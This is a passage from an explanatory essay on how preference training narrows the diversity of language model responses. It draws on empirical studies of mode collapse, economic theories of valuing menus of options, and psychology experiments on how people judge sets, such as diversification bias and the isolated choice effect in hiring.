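To estimate raters' bias toward more probable text, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimated weight on probability was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5. But two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance, and clear writing may also be more predictable, so some of this apparent bias could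 be a reasonable preference.

With this reward, the best policy under the KL penalty is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\tau/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

If many responses are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, and the first sharpens the reference model's existing preferences. If τ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6, and two equally good jokes that the reference model tells 60% and 40% of the time would appear 92% and 8% of the time. The HelpSteer estimates can't go directly into this formula, because they use the average log-probability per token and the formula uses that of the whole response, so they support the direction of the effect more than its size.

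A larger dataset wouldn't help, since a reward model that captured raters' tastes perfectly would capture this one too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues instead change the prompt. In their method, Verbalized Sampling, they ask the model for, say, five jokes about coffee along with the probability of each. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did, and it recovered about two thirds of the diversity that the model had before preference training. When they used the method to ask Claude 4 Sonnet for the names of US states, the probabilities it gave were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text, whereas direct requests kept returning a few states such as California and Texas. Much of the variety evidently remains in the model after training, though ordinary requests rarely bring it out.

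The method's gains may not come from the stated probabilities. In Zhang, Yu and colleagues' tests, the method beat a plain request for a list, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found it similar to, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once. On a set of simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o gave 92.8% of the answers within 100 attempts when given the plain request and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model gave 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with probabilities.

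### How similar models' responses are

Comparing a model before and after preference training gives the most direct evidence of narrowing. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitation and then on human preferences. They generated 16 summaries of each text and measured diversity as one minus the average similarity of the summaries' embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). Diversity was 0.46 after imitation alone and 0.24 after DPO, a method that trains directly on preferences. It was 0.32 after ORPO, another such method.

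The source of the preferences mattered even more. When the preferred responses were a larger model's summaries, diversity fell to 0.07 or 0.08 with methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons. It stayed at 0.22 and 0.25 with two reinforcement learning methods, which train on fresh responses from the model. About 10% of summaries from models trained on the larger model's text followed one template, beginning "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of summaries written by people.

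Training doesn't always narrow what a model says. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the human data they should match, and that training on examples can move models towards the target whether they start with too much variety or too little. That result concerns imitation, though, and the same paper notes that preference training has tended to reduce diversity. Chat formatting can also reduce it. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues trace some of the sameness to the markers that separate a user's words from the model's, and find that it persists at high sampling temperatures.

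Studies of finished models can't separate these causes, but they show how often users get similar responses. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) sent 1,100 open-ended prompts to 20 models, ten times each. They counted two responses as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. They trained a classifier to make this judgment, and it agreed with human labels 79% of the time. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 distinct responses out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8. Smaller models often gave more distinct responses, and Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.7. But its responses were weaker, and it scored 2.8 out of 10 on a measure that combined novelty and quality, below GPT-4o's 3.3.

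Different models also give similar responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 models respond 50 times to each of 100 open-ended requests. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Among one model's responses to the same request, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

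These figures look less extreme beside a suitable comparison. For scale, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. Some convergence therefore remains, because pairs in that test exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

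The same reanalysis tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on requests for metaphors. Responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, so the pattern hasn't gone away. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models compared it to a river in 80.5% of responses. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics, and people have likened it to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

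Two other studies compare models with people. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different companies. When asked for unusual uses of objects such as a fork, the models gave answers about as original as people's, scoring 0.71 against 0.70. But the average distance between two models' answers was 0.46, compared with 0.74 between two people's. Telling the models to be as novel and bold as possible raised the distance between their answers only to 0.58.

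*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (Qiu, Brisebois and Sun, 2025) describes a simpler test, based on recordings of 106 people who had listed words beginning with F for one minute. The researchers asked each model to play each person, given the person's age, education and number of words. The people produced 476 different words between them. The most varied model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226, while GPT-5.2 produced at most 158 and Gemini 3 Pro 73. Anthropic's newer models were less varied than its older ones, but OpenAI's were not. Choosing a model at random for each imitation didn't restore human variety, because the models' vocabularies overlapped. The test compares a model with a population, which is fair for a model that answers millions of people. It doesn't show that a model is less varied than an individual, since one person asked 106 times would surely repeat words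 too.

### When narrowing is a defect

For a question with one right answer, narrowing can be what raters want. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the correct answer and 10% prefer a wrong one by mistake. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β = 0.1, the best policy gives the wrong answer about once in 3.5 billion responses, whereas preference matching would give it once in ten. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about their training data, in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, much of it probably through error. Amplifying the majority then cancels out individual mistakes, as a vote would. Karouzos and colleagues also count it as a gain when summaries of the same article contradict one another less.

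Even when only correctness matters, the best amount of variety depends on how many attempts the user can make. Slocum and colleagues gave models up to 128 attempts at mathematics problems. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but on the hardest school-level problems, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO after 128 attempts, because a model that repeats the same approach will keep failing if that approach is wrong.

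Open-ended requests are different because there may be no mistake for the majority to correct. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 responses to such requests and 25 people judge each of 500 pairs. The raters often disagreed about which response was better. Reward models also tracked the average human rating less well among responses of similar quality, partly because any correlation tends to weaken when the items differ less. Still, if several answers are about equally good, their scores will differ largely because of the reward model's errors and whatever tastes the raters share, and dividing those differences by a small β makes the trained model almost certain to choose one of the answers.

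The votes alone don't distinguish the two kinds of request. A 60 to 40 split produces the same score gap whether raters are comparing dates for a historical event or two jokes, and with the same β and reference probabilities, it leads to the same 98% for the majority's choice. For the date, more certainty is an improvement if the majority is right. For the jokes, raters said only which one they found funnier, not whether they wanted to hear it almost every time.

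## Diversity as a property of menus

Users sometimes receive several responses at once. Someone who asks for ten jokes can read them all and tell only the best. Economists use the word "menu" for a set of options from which someone will later choose. In a lottery, chance picks the one outcome that the person gets. Someone who prefers a varied menu can, with the same tastes, prefer a less varied lottery.

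Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt, and its users fall into two equal groups:

| Response | Value to the first group | Value to the second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the model shows each user one response, C is the best choice, with an average value of 6. If it shows two, the best pair is A and B, because every user then finds a response worth 10. Pairing C with either of the others gives an average of only 8, so the best single response is not in the best pair. But if a developer concluded that the policy should mix A and B equally, and then showed each user only one response, the average value would be 5, lower than the 6 from always showing C.

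Language models often produce several responses by drawing repeatedly from one distribution, which falls between these cases. Let $a$ be the probability of A and also of B, with C taking the remainder. A user in the first group loses 4 points if none of the $k$ draws is A, and another 6 if all of them are B. The second group's losses mirror these, so the average value is

$$10 - 4(1-a)^k - 6a^k$$

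With one draw, this equals $6-2a$, and the best policy always gives C. With two draws, the best policy gives A 40% of the time, B 40%, and C 20%, for an average of 7.6. C is useful again because two independent draws may both give the response a user dislikes. No fixed score for individual responses would make this mixture uniquely best.

### Preference for flexibility

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people rank menus before they choose from them. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, illustrate his idea with someone who must decide now on the menu for a dinner several months away. If this person knows what they will want, they can judge each menu by its best dish, so a menu of fish and steak is no better for them than a menu with only the one they will prefer. Someone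 who prefers the menu with both dishes to either single-dish menu behaves as if unsure which dish they will want.

Besides a complete and transitive ranking of menus, Kreps assumed two things:

1. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
2. If adding some options to a menu gains nothing, adding them after the menu has grown still gains nothing.

He proved that a person whose ranking meets these conditions acts as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued a menu $M$ at

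$$V(M) = \sum_s \max_{b \in M} U(b,s)$$

where $U(b,s)$ is the value of option $b$ under taste $s$. Under each taste the person picks the best option, and the menu's value is the sum of these best values. The formula works equally well for a population whose members have different tastes. In the example above, the two groups of users are the two tastes.

But the list of tastes isn't unique. Dekel and colleagues consider someone who always prefers the longer of two menus. With three options, this person might have three possible tastes, each valuing a different option at 1 and the others at 0. Or the three tastes might rank the options 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, with values of 2, 1 and 0 for first, second and third place. Menus of one, two and three options are worth 1, 2 and 3 under the first list, and 3, 5 and 6 under the second. Longer menus are worth more under both lists, so we can't tell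 from choices between menus which list is right.

Dekel and colleagues resolve this by allowing lotteries on the menu. If a menu has option 1 and a coin flip between options 2 and 3, adding a coin flip between options 1 and 3 is worthless under the first list of tastes. Under the second list, it helps someone who turns out to rank the options 3-1-2, because it avoids the risk of getting option 2 while keeping a chance of option 3. They prove that if every future taste obeys expected utility, the ranking of such menus determines the set of tastes. Raters' comparisons of ordinary sets of responses may therefore not show a developer which users the raters had in mind.

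### When a smaller menu is better

Kreps assumed that an extra option never hurts. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, drop this assumption. Their example is a person who in the morning would rather have a vegetarian lunch but knows that by lunchtime they will crave a hamburger. This person may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers, even if they would resist ordering one. The value of a menu is

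$$U(M) = \max_{x \in M}\big[u(x)+v(x)\big] - \max_{y \in M} v(y)$$

where $u$ measures how good an option is when it is the only one available, and $v$ measures how tempting it is. The person chooses whatever maximises $u+v$ and pays a cost if something more tempting was on the menu.

A student who asks a model for homework help might face the same problem. Suppose a hint has $u=10$ and $v=0$, while a full solution has $u=4$ and $v=3$. The hint alone is worth 10 and the solution alone is worth 4. When the model offers both, the student takes the hint because its $u+v$ is 10 and the solution's is 7, but resisting the solution subtracts 3 points, so the menu is worth 7. If the solution's temptation rises to $v=8$, the student takes the solution, and the menu is worth 4. A developer who looked only at this choice would conclude that the student wanted solutions, although the student would have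 preferred not to see one.

Besides the usual expected utility conditions, Gul and Pesendorfer's formula requires that combining two menus never produce one better than both or worse than both. In the later paper *Temptation–Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini object that this rules out plausible forms of temptation. In an example from their 2001 paper, one menu has a healthy snack and a sweet one, while another has the same healthy snack and a salty one. Someone who might crave either sugar or salt could find the combined menu worse than each of the two, because it would tempt them whichever craving they had. Dekel and colleagues also mention that someone might want a shorter menu simply because long ones take more effort to understand.

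### Counting options

Some writers value choice for its own sake, whatever the person ends up choosing. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, traces one such view to John Stuart Mill, who argued that choosing between alternatives develops a person's faculties. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three conditions for ranking menus by the freedom they offer:

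1. All menus with one option offer the same freedom.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change their ranking.

They proved that the only ranking that meets all three conditions is by number of options. For example, the menus {a, b} and {c, d} must rank equally. By the first condition, {a} and {c} are equal, so adding b to each makes {a, b} equal to {b, c}. Likewise, {b} and {d} are equal, so adding c to each makes {b, c} equal to {c, d}. The same reasoning shows that any two menus of the same size are equal.

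A model could do well on this ranking by offering ten rewordings of one joke. Bervoets and Gravel (2006) give a similar example with transport in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*. Having to drive a blue car may offer as little freedom as having to take the train. But if a red car is added to each menu, the menu with the train should offer more freedom, because a red car differs more from a train than from a blue car. The third condition doesn't allow this. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) notes in *Freedom of choice* that Pattanaik and Xu themselves criticised the condition for ignoring similarity. She treats options as points in space and counts a new one as adding freedom only if it lies outside the range that the others already span.

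The economist Amartya Sen also objected to the first condition. He wanted to walk home, and thought it absurd to say that he would be just as free if he were allowed only to hop home on one leg as if he were allowed only to walk.

Jones and Sugden, whose work the survey also covers, showed that fixing this problem by counting only the options a reasonable person might choose conflicts with the first condition. Suppose every reasonable person prefers a correct answer to a wrong one. Adding the correct answer to a menu with only the wrong one should increase freedom, while adding the wrong answer to a menu with only the correct one should leave it unchanged. The correct answer alone therefore offers more freedom than the wrong answer alone, but under the first condition, the two are equal. So a rater who wants to ignore useless responses must accept that some menus of one response are better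 than others.

### Distances and attributes

A measure of diversity needs some way to account for similarity. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, built one from the distances between pairs of objects. In its simplest form, a new object adds its distance from the nearest object already in the set:

$$v(S \cup \{x\}) - v(S) = \min_{y \in S} d(x,y)$$

The total can depend on the order in which one adds the objects. For example, if three responses are at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line and a single response has no diversity, adding them from left to right gives 1 + 1 = 2, but starting with the two ends gives 2 + 1 = 3. The formula gives the same total in every order only if, among any three objects, the two largest distances are equal. Two rewordings of a joke at distance 1 from each other, and a different joke at distance 5 from both, meet this condition, so their total is 1 + 5 = 6 in any order.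 Weitzman also proposed a more general formula, but Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, point out that under it an object sometimes adds more diversity to a larger set than to a smaller one.

Nehring and Puppe's *A Theory of Diversity* (2002) adds up the weights of attributes instead of distances. Each attribute's weight counts once toward a set's diversity if at least one member has the attribute. For example, whales and rhinoceroses are both mammals, so a set with both counts the weight for "mammal" only once, and its diversity is less than the sum of their separate values. A whale and a shark share no attribute in this example, so their values add up in full.

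Attributes can also describe what users want. The values of A, B and C at the start of this section follow from four attributes. Being the first group's favourite has weight 2, and only A has this attribute. Being acceptable to the first group has weight 3, and both A and C have it. The second group has two attributes with the same weights, but B is its favourite, and B and C are acceptable to it. C is acceptable to both groups, for a total of 6. A has both of the first group's attributes, for 5, and A and B together have all four, for 10. Any of Kreps's sums can be broken down this way if the values aren't negative. Conversely, each weighted attribute acts like a group of users who want any response that has it. So even a developer who values diversity for its own sake has to choose weights, and those weights rank sets of responses as some population of users would.

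Choosing these weights is hard. Ten responses have 1,023 possible attributes, one for each non-empty group of responses that might share something, but only 45 pairs. Distances between pairs are enough only when the attributes overlap in restricted ways. Bervoets and Gravel also doubt that anyone can give such numbers meaning. Biologists may agree that a chimpanzee differs more from a bee than a trout does from a salmon, but not that it differs exactly twice as much. Bervoets and Gravel study a rule that needs only such rankings and compares sets by their two most dissimilar members. But the rule treats a choice between walking and taking the train as no less diverse than a choice among walking, cycling, driving and taking the train, which they concede is counterintuitive.

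None of these measures accounts for the quality of responses unless the weights or distances reflect it. If a developer scored a set of nine jokes by distance alone, adding a string of nonsense would raise the score a lot, because it is very different from the jokes.

### Several attempts and one selection

In programming and mathematics, a test or a proof checker can pick out a correct answer, so a menu is useful if it contains at least one. Developers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt solves a problem with probability $q$, pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-q)^k$, and developers average this over problems.

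To estimate this, developers can draw $n$ attempts at a problem, with $n$ at least $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that include a correct one:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if two of ten attempts are correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Substituting the observed success rate of 20% for $q$ in $1-(1-q)^k$ would give 67%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

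Training can raise accuracy on single attempts while lowering pass@k. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) cites Yue and colleagues' finding that a model trained with reinforcement learning did worse than its base model when both had many attempts.

Cai and Zheng extend the idea from correct answers to users with different tastes. A model draws $k$ responses, and the user picks a favourite. Cai and Zheng then compare this favourite with one response from a rival policy. The model wins if the user likes at least one of its responses as much as the rival's. Their main theorem is that, whatever the mix of tastes, there is a policy whose $k$ independent draws win with probability at least

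$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

against every rival that gives one response. Two draws can guarantee two thirds, and nine can guarantee 90%. The theorem covers users with fixed rankings and users who choose with some randomness.

The proof uses a game with $k+1$ players. Each player chooses a policy and draws one response from it, and the player whose response the user likes best wins. The game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy, so each wins at most one time in $k+1$. At an equilibrium, no player can do better by switching policies, so no rival can beat $k$ draws from the equilibrium policy more often than that. No method can guarantee a better bound for every population, because if users find all responses equally good and choose at random, the rival's response wins one time in $k+1$ whatever the model does.

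Cai and Zheng contrast this with Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that looks for a policy that wins at least half of its one-to-one comparisons against any rival. If A and B are the only possible responses and 51% of users prefer A, that policy always gives A. Drawing ten responses then gives ten copies of A, and 49% of users would still prefer B. Cai and Zheng prove that for some populations, drawing more responses never raises this method's guarantee noticeably above one half.

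A policy that suits menus can serve users who see a single response poorly. Cai and Zheng show that a policy with the full guarantee at $k$ draws still guarantees $\ell/(k+1)$ with only $\ell \le k$ draws. The guarantee for a policy designed for ten draws but used for one is therefore 1/11. The policy may do better than this lower bound, but the bound is far below the one half that Nash learning guarantees with a single draw.

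Win rates also don't measure how much users care. With one draw, an even mixture of A and B from the earlier example wins at least half the time against any rival, and so does always giving C, even though the mixture is worth 5 on average and C is worth 6. With ten draws, the mixture wins at least 99.9% of the time, while ten copies of C still win only half the time against A.

### What raters need to know

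A rater can coherently prefer a larger menu for flexibility or a smaller one to avoid temptation. Ranking menus by their number of options is also coherent, though it ignores how similar the options are. But some apparent preferences over menus are preferences over bundles, where the user receives all the items instead of choosing one. For example, an essay against a policy might add nothing to a neutral summary, but add a lot once an essay in favour is also included. This preference violates Kreps's second condition, but it isn't irrational if the user reads both essays. A rater who compares sets therefore needs to know what users will do with them.

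Raters don't always need to know what other people like. Suppose half of the raters belong to each group in the first example, and each rates a menu by their own favourite in it. They give the pair A and B an average of 10, which is correct for the whole population, even though no rater thought about the other group. Raters also don't have to see sets. If each rater scored A, B and C separately on a common scale, a developer could take each rater's highest score in a menu and average these. The developer would need to keep track of who gave which score, because the pooled averages are 5, 5 and 6, which makes C look best. Votes between single responses contain even less information, since raters would split evenly on every pair of A, B and C. But if they voted between sets, they would all prefer A and B together to C alone.

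This calculation assumes that users can find their favourite. If they pick at random, the pair A and B is worth 5, the same as the lottery. The pair beats C only if users choose the right response more than 60% of the time. That may be easy with jokes, but a patient who sees two different drug doses may have no idea which is correct. Cai and Zheng suggest that a small model could choose for the user, but it would also have to be right more than 60% of the time. Reading a second response also takes time, and if that lowers the pair's value by more than 4 points, C alone is better even for users who always choose correctly.

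A rater who speaks for all users has to know how many people have each taste and how strongly they feel, but the rater's ranking of menus won't reveal the two separately. A response that gives 90% of users 1 extra point raises the average as much as one that gives 10% of users 9 extra points. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) describes this difficulty in separating tastes from beliefs about how likely they are.

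Data on what users later choose can help. Ahn and Sarver combine a person's ranking of menus with how often the person later chooses each option. They show that this determines both the probability of each taste and the strength of preference under it, provided the person correctly anticipates those choices. They also analyse people who overlook some of their future tastes, and raters could likewise overlook some users' tastes. If every rater belonged to the first group and thought only of their own taste, they would see no advantage in adding B to a menu with A. If the developer then offered only A, no user could choose B.

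## How people judge sets

A rater can coherently prefer a varied set of responses, but in many experiments people's judgments of sets disagree with their judgments of the items in them. People who choose several things together tend to pick more variety than people who choose them one at a time. The extra variety looks like a mistake when people are choosing snacks, but it is harder to say whether the joint or the separate choices are wrong when they are choosing job candidates.

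### Snacks chosen in advance

In a 1990 study by Itamar Simonson, students chose a snack for each of three days, either all in advance or one on each day. Of those who chose in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose day by day. *Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) gave its name to people's tendency to plan more variety than they later want.

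They repeated the study with students in weekly classes, who chose from six snacks. Of the 56 students who chose in advance, 25 (45%) picked three different snacks, compared with 3 of the 41 (7%) who chose week by week. The first group averaged 2.27 kinds of snack and the second 1.61, a difference of nearly one standard deviation.

The results gave little support to three explanations that would make planning more variety sensible. Students who tasted all the snacks before choosing still averaged 2.29 kinds, which suggests that they weren't just spreading their risk because they were unsure of their tastes. Wanting to learn what each snack is like doesn't seem to explain the variety either, since students who knew they would get samples of everything straight after choosing averaged 2.14, which wasn't significantly lower. The week-by-week group might also have wanted variety but forgotten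 what they had already eaten. However, such students still averaged only 1.66 when the researchers told them about all three choices at the start and showed them their earlier picks, hardly more than without the reminders.

The students' changes of mind also suggest a mistake. On the second and third days, Read and Loewenstein asked those who had chosen in advance whether they would now prefer a different snack, though they couldn't swap. Of the 84 who gave complete answers, 37 wanted at least one change, and 31 of those 37 wanted changes that reduced variety. Random changes would have added variety more often, since there were six snacks to choose from.

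People seem to choose variety partly because they imagine a week's gap as much shorter than it is, and so expect to tire of their favourite. Among students who picked one snack twice and another once, 65% of those choosing in advance put the snack they picked once in the middle, as if they would need a break from the other, compared with 28% of those choosing week by week. Making the gap more noticeable also reduced variety. When the choices were hypothetical, graduate students choosing for three successive weeks averaged 2.17 different snacks, while those who had first chosen for three successive days averaged 1.90 for the weeks. With real snacks, the averages were 2.29 and 2.00, but the difference was not statistically significant.

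But people also choose variety because they face the choices together. On Halloween in 1993, Read and Loewenstein offered children two kinds of chocolate bar at two neighbouring houses. Thirteen children could take any two bars at one house, and all took one of each. Another 25 took one bar at each house, less than a minute apart, and only 12 ended up with two different bars. Picking at random would give two different bars half the time, so the separate choices showed no taste for variety. The study was small, and the researchers assigned children by the direction they were walking, not at random. Still, both groups went home with two bars, so a wish to have one of each should have affected them equally.

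Read and Loewenstein call this choice bracketing, and it also affects choices between gambles. The number of choices people consider together matters too. In a related study with Colin Camerer, they asked people how many rich desserts they would order during a week-long conference. People who planned the whole week at once chose 2.3 on average, while those who planned the weekdays and the weekend separately chose 4. A rater's preferred mix of responses might depend on whether the rater sees one set of ten or two sets of five.

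Read and Loewenstein think combined choices are usually better than separate ones, because items often affect one another's value, as a tie and a jacket do. They object when people treat unrelated choices as if they were related. They think people also do this when choosing for others, and describe a party whose host had bought several good beers. The guests quickly finished one brand and left the rest. This is only an anecdote, but raters are in the host's position when they choose a set of responses for users.

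### Later enjoyment as a test

If people choose differently in advance and in the moment, one way to decide between the choices is to ask how much they enjoyed the results. Read, Antonides and colleagues (2001), in *Which Is Better*, had participants choose two audio tracks to hear one after the other. Those who chose both tracks at once were more likely to choose a varied pair than those who chose one at a time, but participants liked the low-variety pairs most. However, someone with a strong favourite is more likely both to choose it twice and to enjoy the result, which weakens this comparison.

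In *Is variety the spice of life?*, Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011) avoided this problem by assigning people to repetition or variety at random. They asked 106 people to name their three favourite songs from a list. Some then heard their top choice nine times, while others heard a random mix of all three. People enjoyed the mix more when the songs played back to back, but enjoyed the repeated favourite more when there was a one-minute gap between songs. Both effects were large, with the difference between mix and repetition accounting for 20% of the remaining variation in enjoyment without gaps and 18% with them.

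People who chose in advance didn't allow enough for the gaps. In another experiment, 138 students put together a slideshow of 16 beach photographs, with repeats allowed. Those who chose all the photographs beforehand picked about the same number of different ones whether the gaps between photographs were 0, 30, 60 or 90 seconds. Those who chose each photograph just before seeing it picked fewer different ones as the gaps grew. They also enjoyed the slideshow more, averaging 1.34 on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with −0.06 for those who chose beforehand. If choosing along the way were a pleasure in itself, they would have enjoyed the slideshow more even with no gaps, but in that case the two groups enjoyed it about equally.

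A set-level judgment may exaggerate the value of variety, depending on how people will use the set. A user who asks for ten slogans reads them in one sitting, much as a rater does. A user who asks for a dinner suggestion once a week is more like the people who heard songs with gaps, and may be happy to get a favourite again. A rater who reads ten similar dinner suggestions in a row will find them more tedious than that user would. If ten users each receive one suggestion, none of them experiences repetition.

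How much enjoyment people report also depends on when they are asked. Galak and colleagues mention earlier research by Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman in which participants enjoyed repeating a favourite more than variety but remembered the varied experience more fondly. A developer who surveys users at the end of a month could therefore get a different answer from one who asks after each response.

### Hiring one person or a team

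In the snack studies, people eat the items they choose, so their own enjoyment is a natural standard. Hiring is closer to the case of the software engineers, where variety matters mainly to people other than the one who chooses. *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2020) reports six preregistered experiments with 3,509 participants. Some participants filled one position and others filled several. In the first experiment, the positions were five jobs at a technology company, each with three candidates. For four of the jobs, one candidate was a woman with a middling amount of experience, so choosing her meant passing over someone with more.

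The table gives the share of choices that went to women.

| Choice | Choosing one | Choosing several |
|---|---|---|
| Technology jobs, first experiment | 7.4% | 18.0% |
| Authors for a school English course | 24.0% | 29.5% |
| Technology jobs, second experiment | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Technology jobs, third experiment | 15.0% | 25.3% |
| The same, when told that the company values diversity | 36.5% | 37.1% |
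| Leader of a team in a real business competition | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Speakers at a real academic conference | 32.2% | 45.8% |

In every experiment, people who chose several candidates picked a higher share of women than people who chose one. The gap was 5.5 to 25 percentage points when nobody had mentioned diversity. The results of the experiment on choosing authors and the second experiment on technology jobs were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the others were clearer. Chang and colleagues call this the isolated choice effect. When they swapped the candidates' genders so that most were women, people choosing one candidate picked a lower share of men than people choosing several, so the effect concerns variety and not only women.

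The explanations for the snack results don't fit these hiring choices, because participants had no reason to expect to tire of similar candidates and were not going to work with anyone they hired. Chang and colleagues argue that people filling one position don't think about the mix of people, because one person can't be diverse. On a scale from 1 to 7, people choosing one candidate rated their attention to diversity at 3.32, compared with 4.03 for people choosing several, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in how often they chose women. When the researchers told participants that the company strongly valued diversity, the gap almost vanished, because people filling one position chose women about as often as people filling all five.

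Mentioning diversity in the instructions may not be enough if raters still judge single responses. The hiring experiments produced a mixture because they added up choices by many people who disagreed. RLHF would instead push the model towards whichever kind of picture most raters chose, so the instruction could change which kind the model favours without producing a mix.

The isolated choice effect also doesn't extend to every kind of variety. Jolles, Juanchich and Piccoli (2023), in *Too Old to Be a Diversity Hire*, replaced the women with men in their sixties or early seventies and ran five preregistered experiments with more than 4,000 people in Britain. In the first, people filling several jobs chose the older candidate 11.8% of the time, compared with 6.6% for people filling one job. The next three experiments found differences of 2.1, 0.9 and −0.4 percentage points, none statistically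 significant, and the five experiments showed no overall effect.

One possible reason for this is that the older candidates were too weak, so Jolles and colleagues gave some of them as much experience as the best younger candidate. More of them were hired, but choosing several people at once didn't help them any more than before. Participants may also have satisfied a wish for diversity by choosing a young Black candidate, whom they often picked for one of the jobs. When the researchers replaced him with a white candidate, there was still no effect for age.

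In the fifth experiment, one job had a young woman among its candidates. People filling several jobs chose her 69% of the time, compared with 57% for people filling one, but there was no overall increase for older men. The researchers also told some participants that the company wanted more women, older people and people who weren't white. This raised the hiring of older candidates from 17% to 35%, but among those told this, people filling several jobs chose slightly fewer older candidates than people filling one (33% compared with 36%).

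Seeing a whole set apparently helps people act on the kinds of variety they already care about or notice. Raters shown ten pictures of software engineers may object if all ten are men but overlook that all ten are under thirty. They may also overlook patterns that the instructions don't mention, such as ten answers to a medical question all relying on the same assumption.

### Judging a set as a whole

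Developers would often ask raters to score a finished set, which is different from choosing its members. Such scores can fall when the set gets better. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) compared the prices people would pay for two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones, according to the reference entry *less is better effect*. The larger set is worth at least as much, since the owner can throw the broken pieces away.

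Psychology of Games' *Less Humble Bundles Are More* (2013) reports that people who saw both sets offered about $32 for the larger and $30 for the smaller. But people who saw only one set offered about $23 for the larger and around $30 for the smaller. Psychologists call judging the sets together joint evaluation and judging one alone separate evaluation. A close replication, *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023), describes its results as mostly successful.

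People may judge a set by the average quality of its items instead of the total. If an intact piece counts as 1 and a broken one as 0, the larger set has a higher total, 31 against 24, but a lower average, 0.78 against 1. Averaging would be a serious error when judging a list of responses. Adding a bad joke to a list of nine good ones does little harm to someone who wants one good joke, but it would lower the list's average score.

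However, if the ten jokes are a sample of a model's output and each user will get one at random, the average is the right measure of quality, though raters could supply it by scoring each joke separately.

Hsee's explanation is broader than averaging. When people judge something alone, they rely on features that are easy to evaluate, even if others matter more. Broken plates in a set of dinnerware are easy to recognize as a flaw, but few people know whether 24 or 31 pieces is a lot. The effect also appears when there are no items to average. Hsee asked students what they would pay for ice cream on a beach. Students who saw just one serving offered an average of $2.26 for 7 ounces overflowing a small cup, or $1.66 for 8 ounces in a large, partly empty cup. Those who saw both servings offered $1.56 for the 7 ounces and $1.85 for the 8.

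The diversity of a set of responses, like the size of a dinnerware set, may be hard to judge without another set for comparison. A rater who sees ten story openings with four distinct plots may not know whether four is many or few, but will easily notice an opening that makes no sense. If so, rating one set at a time would give too much weight to a few bad responses and too little to variety. Showing two sets side by side, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues' method does, should make differences in variety easier to see. But it could also make raters care about differences that users would not notice, since users usually see the output of only one model.

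### Ratings of sets of model responses

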